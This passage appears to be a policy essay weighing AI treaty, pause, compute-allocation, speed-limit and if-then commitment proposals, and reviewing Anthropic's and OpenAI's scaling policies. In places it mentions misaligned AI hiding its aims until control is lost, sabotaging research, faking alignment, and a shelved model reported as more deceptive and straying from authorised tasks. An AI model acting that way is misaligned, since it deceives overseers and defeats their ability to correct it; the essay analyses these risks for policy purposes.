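States face a related choice when they consider the treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares want, under which they would not develop superintelligence or permit activities that materially advance towards it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026) uses this treaty as one of the trial cases for its proposed method of showing whether decision-makers understand a decision well enough to take it. The method requires a statement of what happens if the decision is wrong and whether anyone can reverse it.

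| Decision | Consequence if it is wrong | Can a state reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the treaty and keep developing AI | Human extinction | It could sign later and stop |
| Sign and halt development | The state forgoes economic, military, political, scientific and medical benefits, and may fall behind states that do not sign or comply | It could withdraw and resume |

The two errors are not equally correctable, although the last column makes them look that way. A state can sign later only if the catastrophe has not yet happened. Barrett and colleagues divide the case for the treaty into four claims, and the last is that the first lethal failure is final, partly because a misaligned system would hide its aims until people had lost control. If that is right, a government that refuses to sign may never get the warning that would change its mind. Withdrawing from a treaty is easier, although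 it would not bring back people who died while cures were delayed.

The list also leaves out the worst consequence of signing. It describes states outside the treaty only as competitors that may become richer or stronger, but if one of them built a misaligned superintelligence, the signatories would die too (the −29 in the bottom row of the table). Extinction therefore belongs in both rows of the list. Signing could still be the right choice, because each state that stays outside adds another source of danger. The decision depends on how far the treaty would reduce the number of states that build superintelligence.

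Barrett and colleagues point out that the choice between signing and refusing assumes that states must act together and act now, and that developers will keep using present training methods. It omits catastrophes that malicious people could cause with weaker systems, and anything a state might do on its own. They also find that Yudkowsky and Soares argue much more fully that the danger is real than that the treaty is urgent or the best remedy. A reader could therefore accept the whole case about the danger and still be unsure whether to sign.

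### Which numbers matter

Barrett and colleagues ask decision-makers whether their decision depends on each gap in their knowledge. They can safely leave open any gap that doesn't affect the decision. The same test applies to the numbers in the AI table. Each line below changes one number and keeps the credences at 50, 20, 15 and 15 percent. The middle columns give each option's total advantage over the other, weighted by credence.

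| Change | In favour of building | In favour of waiting | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.60 | 2.85 | Wait |
| Delay destroys the whole benefit | 1.99 | 2.85 | Wait |
| A catastrophe is ten times as bad | 14.9 | 29.6 | Wait |
| A catastrophe is a tenth as bad | 0.27 | 0.18 | Build |
| The rival's risk is 40%, not 30% | 3.10 | 2.85 | Build |
| Building has only an even chance of pre-empting the rival | 0.10 | 3.15 | Wait |
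| Half of dangerous systems pass the developer's tests after the wait | 1.60 | 1.43 | Build |

The loss from delay matters little. Even if waiting meant giving up the system for good, the 0.9 and 0.2 in the top rows would be too small to outweigh the −19. Making a catastrophe ten times worse also hardly changes the balance, because it raises the stakes in both bottom rows. Making it much less bad reverses the result once the break-even risk rises above about 6 percent, so someone with a higher break-even risk than that should build, given these credences.

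The second row has a separate problem because it compares stakes across two moral views. The table sets the benefit at 1 on both views and reduces the loss from 99 to 3. If we instead keep the loss at 99 and raise the benefit to 33, building beats waiting by 1.32 in that row instead of 0.04. The total in favour of building would then rise to 1.85, which is still too low.

The rival's risk matters much more. Building has the higher expected value if that risk exceeds about 38 percent, and the smaller maximum regret if it exceeds 39 percent. If pre-emption works, building is the maximin choice whenever the rival is even slightly more dangerous than the developer.

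Poor tests also make waiting less valuable. If half of dangerous systems pass, waiting is worth about −9.5 in the third row instead of 0, and building now is slightly better. But a developer that knew its tests were this poor would do better still by ignoring a pass and not building at all. This is equivalent to the line in which delay destroys the whole benefit, where not building wins by 2.85 to 1.99.

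## Which policies hold up whichever premise fails?

Besides building now or waiting, a developer or a government can build slowly, build only while the risk stays under a limit, or say in advance what evidence would make it stop. Someone who does not know which premise is false might prefer one of these policies if it does tolerably well whichever one it is. The most detailed proposals are for a government that regulates all the companies in its country. That authority makes restraint at home much easier, but it does not extend to foreign rivals.

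### Four ways to slow the frontier

Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. The group's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, sets out four options the United States could pursue alone, roughly in order of difficulty.

The simplest policy is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers, which would leave none for training. Engineers could still make existing models cheaper to run, and companies might stockpile training data for later. The group regards the pause as a stopgap.

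The second option lets training continue with less computing power. Companies might have to use at least 70 percent of their computing power to serve customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. A regulator would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, since many projects are both. Companies would therefore have to publish the code and results of their safety work, with limited exceptions. If a company used the safety share to improve its own models, its competitors could use the results without funding the work.

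Another possible policy is a lag, under which companies could use a model to help with AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. This would slow AI development a great deal if AI is about to speed up its own development dramatically, and much less otherwise, so people who disagree about how fast AI will improve itself could all accept it. The lag would also delay when a misaligned model could sabotage research or pass its goals on to its successor.

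The last option is a ceiling on risk. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the existential risk each company poses over a coming period, and the government would forbid anything above, say, 1 percent a month. The AI Futures Project considers this the best option in principle, because companies could move quickly when it was safe and would gain from using safer methods even if those methods were less efficient. It may also be the easiest to corrupt, because companies would press the assessors for low estimates and a government could use a subjective judgement to punish a company it disliked.

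The ceiling looks like a bar, but the group did not derive it from a view about how much risk is acceptable. It started from what the United States could achieve without losing its lead over China. In its example, AI takes 18 months at full speed to go from automating all software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly every cognitive task, and that period carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Careful regulation might cut the risk to 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead. Spread over three companies, that is roughly 1 percent per company per month. (Three companies that each ran a 1 percent risk every month for 18 months would have a 42 percent chance of causing at least one catastrophe.)

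The group concedes that this ceiling is enormously high, and notes that American regulators allow at most one chance in a billion of a catastrophic failure per aircraft flight-hour. Someone who would tolerate at most a 1 percent risk from the whole enterprise could accept the ceiling only as a way to limit harm if restraint is infeasible.

### A ceiling with a deadline

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a government can promise to limit both the monthly risk and the delay. In the model, a developer divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed the shares are 45, 50 and 5 percent, and the total doubles every six months. Capability research leads to stronger models, which in turn speed up that research. Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S, that makes every later model less dangerous. The hazard,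 which is the monthly rate of catastrophe, is

hazard = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

Here h is the danger of running the current model for a month, k is the danger of each step to a stronger model, and speed is how fast capability is rising. The hazard halves whenever S grows by 0.69. Slowing down spreads the same steps over more months, so it doesn't reduce the danger from the steps, and it lengthens the time spent running each dangerous model. It therefore helps mainly through the safety research people do in the meantime.

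Nobody has measured how much safety research achieves. Gan treats the AI Futures Project's fall from 75 to 40 percent as the effect of a 12-month pause and chooses a productivity value that reproduces it. At that value, a month of safety research at the usual 5 percent share removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. The scenario's numbers are the modelled implications of judgements about risk, not forecasts.

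The ceiling in the scenario is a hazard of 4.9 percent a month, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. Under the deadline, no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, because a rival would need about a year to catch up. The government has to commit to both the ceiling and the deadline before it knows how productive safety research is.

Without any safety knowledge, running the final model would carry a hazard 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. At the fitted productivity, with all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so meeting the ceiling takes at least 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months (18 at full speed plus 12 of delay). If safety research has less than 0.57 (17.2/30) of its fitted productivity, no rule can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

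That limit is generous, because it leaves no computing power for building anything. Gan also describes a policy in which the developer puts everything into safety research for 12 months and does not advance, then follows the full-speed schedule a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so capability research needs only 12.5 percent of it instead of 50, and the rest can go to safety. This policy is known to keep both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. Whether any policy does so between 0.57 and 0.69 is an open question.

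At a productivity of 0.69, the policy leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed and fitted productivity. Customers get nothing for 30 months, but they lose only 13 percent of the value of five years of service, because growing computing power makes the later years worth much more.

If a government could rule out safety research being less productive than the fitted estimate, it could ask much less of the developer. The developer would do only safety research for seven and a half months, then leave customers 39 percent of its computing power. The risk would again be about 8 percent, but customers would lose only 4.1 percent of five-year service value. Better evidence about what safety research achieves would therefore be valuable even if we learned nothing from it about how dangerous AI is.

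A risk of 8 percent is acceptable to someone whose limit is 25 percent but far too high for someone whose limit is 1 percent. The policy exceeds the 1 percent limit even before development resumes, because running the first model during the year of research carries a risk of about 1.2 percent. If the original estimate was too high, and every danger in the model is reduced so that full speed carries a 20 percent risk, the policy's remaining risk falls to 1.3 percent, or to 0.3 percent at the fitted productivity.

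### Why a late pause can raise the risk

During a pause, companies stop taking steps to stronger models but go on running the ones they have. In Gan's model, another month of pause is worth

m × A − w

where m is the safety knowledge gained in the month, A is the total hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard of running the current model. At the start of the scenario this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or 0.117, so a pause is clearly worthwhile. Later the current model is more dangerous and there is less hazard left to prevent. A pause that begins after about month 16 raises the risk. If all computing power goes to customers during the pause, as in the AI Futures Project's first option, the turning point comes about a month earlier.

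This leaves little room for error, because capability does not pass the halfway mark until month 15, and three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. A government that waits for unmistakable signs of danger could easily pause too late.

The AI Futures Project prefers to slow down late, when smarter AIs can help with safety research. Gan's figures support this only if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of what people learn early no longer applies to the final models. The best time to begin a 12-month pause then moves from the start to month 9, but the gain is modest, with a remaining risk of 27 percent instead of 30. Either change alone makes almost no difference.

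If computing power keeps growing, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by almost 5 percentage points, even if safety research achieves nothing. This is because the developer resumes with more computing power and passes quickly through the most dangerous models. The same pause raises the risk if it starts after month 13. This result assumes that going faster does not make each step more dangerous, which people who fear a sudden jump after a pause would dispute.

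### If safety research may be weak

Gan also tests six rules under ten assumptions about safety research. One assumption is that the research is only a quarter as productive, and another is that half the knowledge fails to carry over to stronger models. The probability of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent under all ten assumptions, and the table shows how much each rule changes it. The first five rules each use the full year of delay, and the last uses none.

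| Rule | Central scenario | Least favourable version | Most favourable version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety research | −58.6 points | −15.3 | −70.9 |
| Pause, with capability research's share moved to safety | −54.8 | −20.8 | −67.8 |
| Pause, with all computing power for customers | −12.3 | −6.4 | −16.7 |
| Monthly risk ceiling | −10.5 | +24.5 | −73.7 |
| Lag on models used for research | −6.8 | +12.1 | −36.0 |
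| Minimum share for safety, taken from customers | −29.1 | −7.4 | −43.7 |

The ceiling's poor result differs from the 8 percent figure because the developer complies differently here. It goes at full speed until it reaches the ceiling after 13 months, then slows down only as much as it must. In the central scenario this leaves a risk of 64.5 percent, compared with 2 percent if the developer starts with a year of safety research under the same ceiling and deadline. If safety research is weak, the developer spends many months just below the ceiling and the risk accumulates. A monthly ceiling is therefore a poor safeguard on its own, and a government should also limit the total risk or require safety research early.

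The last rule is less effective than the first two, but it lets the developer keep its full lead, because customers give up the computing power and capability research continues as before. If safety research turns out to be useless, this rule leaves the risk unchanged, while the minimum shares in the first row raise it by 5.4 points and the lag raises it by 16.8.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses minimax regret to choose a rule for dividing compute before anyone knows how safety research works. Regret is the extra probability of catastrophe compared with the best fixed rule for someone who did know. The developer must meet the 12-month deadline, and customers may lose at most 11.5 percent of the services they would otherwise receive during the 18 months. The chosen rule keeps capability research at 50 percent of compute, raises safety research from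 5 to 14.5 percent, and leaves 35.5 percent for customers.

Gan considers 13 possibilities. The rule has no regret in the ten where safety work does not also make models more capable, and at most 5.9 points of regret in the other three. A government would therefore lose little by committing to this rule before it knew how productive safety research was, and would gain more from finding out how much of that research also advances capabilities. But if customers cannot use the computing power freed when development ends, the best rule also cuts capability research, to 41 percent.

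The rule has low regret but still leaves a 58 percent chance of catastrophe in the central case, and 97 percent if safety research is a quarter as productive. Its regret is low because it is compared only with other ways of finishing the most advanced system within a year of the full-speed date. If not building were one of the options, the regret could be more than ten times as large.

### Speed limits that follow the evidence

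*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a regulator that knows less than the company it regulates. A technology is either good or bad for society, and the company decides how far to scale it up over time but can never scale it back. The company learns both by scaling up and by waiting. It is more eager to go ahead than society would want, either because others bear some of the harm or because it captures a large part of the gains. The regulator may use taxes, caps or both.

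An adaptive speed limit is a cap on how far the company may have scaled up by each date. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose itself, given what it knows, and revises the cap as it learns more. The company may do as it likes below the cap and pays no tax.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem is that no policy has a better worst case than the speed limit across all the ways the company might learn and all the degrees of eagerness their model allows. If the company knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, the regulator can do no better than choose the level itself, so no policy can guarantee more than that. The speed limit guarantees that much because a company goes more slowly than the cap only if it has learned something worrying or wants to wait for news. When a company that is too eager holds back, society has at least as much reason as the company to want the delay.

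The second theorem applies when the technology has a finite number of possible levels. In that case, the speed limit is the only one of the policies with this guarantee that the regulator would never later want to replace. If a company expected the regulator to replace a policy, it could behave in ways meant to influence the change.

Both theorems assume a regulator that wants what is good for society, can observe how far the company has scaled, and can enforce an absolute limit. The limit protects against ignorance about the company but not against errors in the regulator's own risk estimate or bar, because the regulator calculates the limit from both. The theorems also leave out foreign rivals. Koh and Sanguanmoo do not say who should set the limit or where it should be.

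They say that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, since more powerful systems have not done significant harm and have taught people a great deal. An adaptive limit could have risen as that evidence came in. But a regulator would raise the limit too far if it treated the record of weaker systems as strong evidence about a system that could escape control.

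### Commitments that evidence triggers

A developer can also promise to act when particular evidence appears. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains such promises in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under such a promise, if a model has a certain capability, the developer will delay deployment or development until certain protections are in place.

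In Karnofsky's main example, the trigger is a model whose advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer must then ensure that even determined users cannot get this advice, and store the model so securely that terrorists are very unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot do both should not release the model or even keep it.

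People can agree to this commitment without agreeing on the risk estimate. Those who expect the dangerous capability soon will expect the protections soon, while those who think it will never arrive will expect to pay for little more than testing. A company's staff can also learn from the commitment what they need to have ready and when.

The trigger for action has to come before the danger. Safety tests are usually easier than the real task, and better prompting or further training may bring out abilities that a first test missed. Karnofsky therefore recommends a buffer, so that the developer acts when tests suggest a capability is near. In Gan's scenario the buffer would have to be long, because models cover the upper half of the capability range in about three months, while researchers need at least 17 months to make the final model meet the ceiling.

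A developer also has to choose the trigger before it has a model that might meet it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on LessWrong, imagines a promise that someone could have written in 2020 to pause if an AI appeared to deceive people or pretended to be aligned. The post observes that models have since done this or come close, and argues that companies should now honour the promise they would have made. Without a written commitment, a company can easily decide afterwards that only a worse sign would justify a pause, and by then the model may be a valuable product. Even a written trigger can fail if the company rewrites it, as OpenAI was doing when it slowed the release of Astra.

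The same example shows that people can choose a trigger badly. Deception by a weak model is a warning, but the model may be unable to do much damage. A long pause at that point would have prevented researchers from studying the models that followed. A commitment can allow for such mistakes by stating what evidence would justify moving the trigger and who outside the company must agree.

*Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* applies the idea to states. One objection raised in discussion of the proposal is that countries would "race to the brink" and then have to hope they could stop. If training the dangerous model is the irreversible step, testing the finished model comes too late, so the treaty's trigger has to depend on weaker models or on a forecast.

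### Where each policy still fails

| Policy | The risk estimate is too high | The bar is too strict | No premise fails | Restraint is infeasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Delays a safe system | Delays an acceptable system | Helps if it is early and people use it for safety research, but building resumes afterwards | Lasts only as long as the lead |
| Minimum share for safety research, taken from customers | Customers lose some services | Customers lose some services | Lowers the risk, but not to 1 percent | Costs no lead, but does not make the rival safer |
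| Lag on research models | Little effect if AI does not speed up research | Delays an acceptable system | May raise the risk if safety research is weak | Uses up the lead |
| Monthly risk ceiling | Works if assessors recognise that the risk is low | Blocks an acceptable system until someone raises the ceiling | Fails if the ceiling is looser than the bar | The rival is not under the ceiling |
| Adaptive speed limit | The cap rises as evidence arrives | The cap stays too low | Works if the regulator reads the evidence correctly | Holds back only companies the regulator can reach |
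| If-then commitment | Costs little, because the trigger never fires | May stop an acceptable system | Works if tests detect the danger in time | Stops the developer while the rival continues |

These policies work best when the doubt is about the risk estimate, because three of them loosen or never take effect if the evidence is reassuring. None of them corrects a mistaken safety standard, because setting the ceiling, the speed limit or the trigger requires choosing a standard first.

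Infeasible restraint is the hardest case, but governments can still prepare for it. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) call their 23 recommendations "low-regret". One is to use talks with China to write joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify compliance, which the Institute for Progress, the report's publisher, says would "create option value for international cooperation". Both governments could then start sooner if they later want an agreement, and little is lost if nobody needs one.

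We can use the earlier payoffs to compare Gan's policy, a year of safety research followed by building, with building now and with waiting. Success is worth 1, a catastrophe −99, and delay destroys a fifth of the benefit. We assume that safety research has 0.69 of its fitted productivity, so that a year of it before building cuts a 20 percent risk to 1.3 percent. We also assume that the rival needs more than a year to catch up and gives up once the developer has built.

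| What is true | Build now | Wait | Safety research first, then build |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk estimate is wrong | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| The bar is wrong | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| No premise fails | −19 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Restraint is infeasible | −19 | −29 | −0.5 |
| Average, with credences of 50, 20, 15 and 15 percent | −5.21 | −3.96 | 0.40 |

These figures combine two models with different assumptions, so only large differences between the columns are meaningful. Researching first is the best or nearly the best option in every row. Even where no premise fails, it is only slightly worse than not building.

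This advantage depends on productive research and a long enough lead. If safety research achieves nothing, the risk stays at about 20 percent and the average falls to −5.4, slightly worse than building now. If the rival builds during the year of research, the value in the bottom case falls to −29 and the average to −3.9, about the same as waiting.

An if-then commitment would solve part of this problem. The developer could promise to resume building only if outside assessors judged that the year's research had lowered the risk by a stated amount. If the research failed and others could also hold back, the developer would not build, and the result would be 0 instead of −19. If it failed and restraint was infeasible, the developer would again have to choose between building at a 20 percent risk and letting a rival build at 30 percent.

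## If building goes ahead, should the standard be rewritten?

A developer that decides to build a system its standard rules out can either change the standard first or leave it in place and admit that the system falls short. The system and its danger may be the same either way, but the choice affects what the developer must show about its next system and what other developers can cite when they want to do the same.

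Suppose a developer limits risk to 1 percent, then doubles the limit for each new generation of models because it cannot meet the old one. Each revision looks modest next to the one before, but after five of them the limit is 32 percent. If the developer had kept the limit at 1 percent and published every breach, anyone could see that the fifth system had 32 times the allowed risk. But staff who miss a fixed target five times in a row stop planning to meet it, and a standard that every available design fails doesn't help them choose the least dangerous one.

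### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic (2023) made the best-known promise of this kind in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels for dangerous pathogens. ASL-2 covered the models of the day. ASL-3 covered models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to act and copy themselves without help. A catastrophe meant harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is much smaller than extinction. Each level required safeguards, and Anthropic promised to stop making its models more capable, or to delay deploying them, whenever it could not put those safeguards in place.

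Anthropic rejected, in a footnote, the reasoning it later adopted. It could relax a safeguard if the world's defences against a danger improved, but not because other companies' models were just as dangerous. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces the history of an exception Anthropic left itself. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it could do so if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and press the American government to act.

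Few people paid attention to this exception, partly because Anthropic emphasised the pledge. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of the policy. In version 2.2, in May 2025, it still promised to restrict deployment and further scaling if it could not show that its safeguards were adequate.

According to Anthropic (2026), the policy led the company to build better classifiers, which are programs that screen users' requests and a model's answers for material on weapons. Anthropic switched on the full set of ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it could no longer make a strong case that its models were below the threshold for biological weapons.

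That same month, Anthropic made the ASL-3 security requirement easier to meet. The requirement stopped covering theft by sophisticated insiders, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). Previously, it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the danger came mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that few employees were able to steal one. This rewrite was based on the risk estimate, and the argument is reasonable. But Anthropic relaxed the requirement just as it began to apply, which is a reason to check the argument carefully.

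### What version 3.0 changed

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk reliably low. Anthropic hopes to promote the industry-wide recommendations through example, research and lobbying, but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

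The difference is largest for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that nobody could use or steal it to cause a catastrophe, not even the developer's own chief executive or a team backed by a leading state, and that the model is unlikely to cause one by itself. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security projects, keep and analyse records of all critical development work, assess its models' alignment, get better at attacking its own safeguards, and publish reports on the risk. It could do all of this without reaching the level of safety it recommends for the industry.

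Anthropic also made three commitments that depend on its competitors. They remain in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | To make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay until it can, for as long as it has a significant lead |
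| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for its safety | To match or exceed their reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

The table omits the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless, or nobody can tell whether one is. Anthropic has not promised to delay in that case, but it says it would strongly consider it.

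The first two commitments also depend on what counts as highly capable. Under version 3.4, a model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has roughly doubled in speed for reasons that probably include automated research. The July revision clarified that a large contribution from AI does not count if overall progress is steady or slowing. Two months later, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He did not say whether the pace had doubled. Anthropic decides whether its models have crossed the threshold.

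### Which premise did Anthropic say had failed?

Anthropic's main argument in the policy is that if it paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME in an interview quoted by Futurism that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

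A developer that builds for this reason has to admit openly that its system fails the standard, and version 3.0 partly does this. It keeps the stricter requirements as industry-wide recommendations, and Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months that discusses whether it is meeting them. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that rivals would be dangerous anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, must approve the report. Anthropic has rewritten the rule that binds it but kept the old aim as a measure of how far it falls short. It also considered a much worse rewrite, which was to define the higher safety levels so that it could easily comply, but rejected this because it would undermine the policy's purpose.

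In other respects, the change does not fit the reason for it. Anthropic wrote in February that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", and it kept those words in July. It expected restraint to fail, but the October 2024 exception already let it lower its safeguards if that happened. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start with strict requirements that it could relax if rivals were careless, whereas it now starts with weaker ones and will tighten them only if rivals are careful or it has a clear lead. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, adds that Anthropic is now willing to cross a dangerous threshold first, even if doing so adds a lot of risk. A fear of being the only company to hold back does not justify crossing first.

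The company's announcement gives three further reasons. The first is that the evidence on risk is ambiguous. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't argue that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. This uncertainty about the risk estimate doesn't show that the estimate is too high. The second reason is that American politics has turned against regulation, which is relevant to whether all developers can hold back together. The third is that Anthropic may be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. It cites a report in which the research organisation RAND calls security against the most capable attackers "currently not possible". But the argument against building starts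 from the premise that the standard is unmet, so that premise can't also be a reason to reject the argument.

Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite at Anthropic, explains the change differently in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which gives his personal views. He says the rewrite's main purpose was to correct design flaws, and that neither a high risk from current models nor any recent loss of hope in regulation prompted it. The company's leadership thought its models had a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to protect the models from state-backed thieves by then without drastically slowing development, perhaps for years. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would therefore have been extremely damaging to the company, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that none had. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable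 judgements as a result.

This is a good reason to change a standard, and it could hold even if all three premises were true. A standard that tempts a company to underestimate risk is a bad check on whether the risk is below the bar. But the temptation arises because the company that would have to pause also decides whether it must. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and reduced the temptation by giving that decision to outsiders. It took a step toward that in September 2026, when Amodei promised outside evaluators the same kind of access to the company that employees have.

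### Was it better to drop the pledge openly?

Williams and Freund compare three options Anthropic had. It could have kept the pledge and paused, which Anthropic thought would mean falling behind and losing its influence on safety. It could have kept the pledge and used the exception when the time came, but it would then have been tempted to argue that its models added little risk even if they added a lot. The third option was to drop the pledge, explain why, and become more open in other ways. Williams and Freund prefer this one because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company will not follow. They first reacted negatively to the new policy, but changed their minds because of the Risk Reports, which also cover some models used only inside the company.

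Their objection to using the exception also applies to the policy they prefer. Under version 3.0, Anthropic can still justify building by arguing that doing so adds little to the risk others pose, and can avoid the extra approval by arguing that the overall risk is low. They also concede that Anthropic writes most of the evidence about itself. They suggest it could have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval for its most capable models.

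Mowshowitz agrees that admitting the change early was better than quietly breaking the promise just before a release, but he still considers it a broken promise because people had relied on the policy. When a critic complained in 2023 that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to change course. Habryka had repeatedly warned them that no company could secure its models against state hackers, and that Anthropic would change that requirement before having to meet it. He thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should hold the company responsible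 for making the promise.

Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic gave a misleading impression of how firm the pledge was. He wants people to judge each revision by whether it improves the policy, without presuming that loosening a commitment is bad. Mowshowitz answers that the commitment had force because people would be angry if it were broken. Mowshowitz has the better argument. A company can always find merit in a change that lets it continue, so a promise it may revise whenever that seems sensible does not bind it when it most wants to go ahead.

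Karnofsky's reasons for not waiting are stronger. Had Anthropic waited, its staff would have had two incompatible plans in the meantime, one for reaching very low risk and one for doing what they could in the time available. He also expected that if Anthropic used the exception in the present political climate, nobody would be alarmed, and other companies would learn that they could drop a commitment once it became inconvenient. But they may learn the same thing from the rewrite. Eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks since 2023, and Williams and Freund worry that some will now weaken theirs without publishing anything in return. Chris Painter of METR, which evaluates AI models, fears a "frog-boiling" effect, in which the danger rises gradually and never sets off an alarm, as with the doubling limit.

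Since dropping the pledge, Anthropic has shown some restraint it had not promised. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that, around the time of the rewrite, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind were suggesting that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. Nine months later, Anthropic announced the six-week delay to its next frontier model. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that it may extend the delay in January. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

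Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for a long time at a significant cost to itself. Six weeks is not long, and the cost is unclear, since *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares rose on the news. The delay is good evidence that a leading company can slow down briefly without a rule forcing it to. It is weak evidence about whether Anthropic would accept the years of delay that Karnofsky thought the old standard might require.

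Anthropic's non-binding safety goals have also had some effect. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company planned to become better at finding flaws in its own safeguards than all the participants in its public bounty programme combined. It reached this goal in October, almost three months early. Karnofsky argues that people work hardest towards targets that are ambitious but achievable, as a runner does better by trying to beat a personal best than a world record. That is a reason to set reachable targets for day-to-day work, but not to replace the standard with them, because the level of safety that people can reach in a year may be far below the level at which building is acceptable.

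### OpenAI's clause and the model it shelved

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework kept the company's safety requirements in place but allowed it to adjust them if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

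The claim that restraint is infeasible supports this clause better than it supports Anthropic's rewrite. The clause keeps the requirements in force until a release, which outsiders can observe, whereas Anthropic rewrote its standard based on a forecast. The final condition also limits a race to the bottom, because two companies that followed it could not keep undercutting each other.

How much the clause permits depends on the type of danger. If one company already sells a model that helps people make biological weapons, a second such model may add little risk, because a terrorist needs only one. But each system that might escape human control is a separate source of danger. In the earlier example, adding a careful developer's system with a 20 percent risk raised the total risk from 30 to 44 percent. OpenAI could not honestly call that increase negligible, so the clause would rarely excuse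 building a system that might take control.

In September 2026, OpenAI's standards also led it to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) quotes the safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorised. OpenAI gave up a product in a competitive market, which is evidence that voluntary standards can have some effect despite competition.

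But OpenAI had already trained GPT-6.1 Astra, so its standard prevented only the release. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. It is easier for a company to respect a standard that it expects its next model to meet, so this example does not show what OpenAI would do if no later model could pass.

### Three reasons to keep building

In Amodei's November essay, the case for continuing rests on three claims: stopping is infeasible, stopping is undesirable, and AI can be built safely. Different evidence would undermine each claim.

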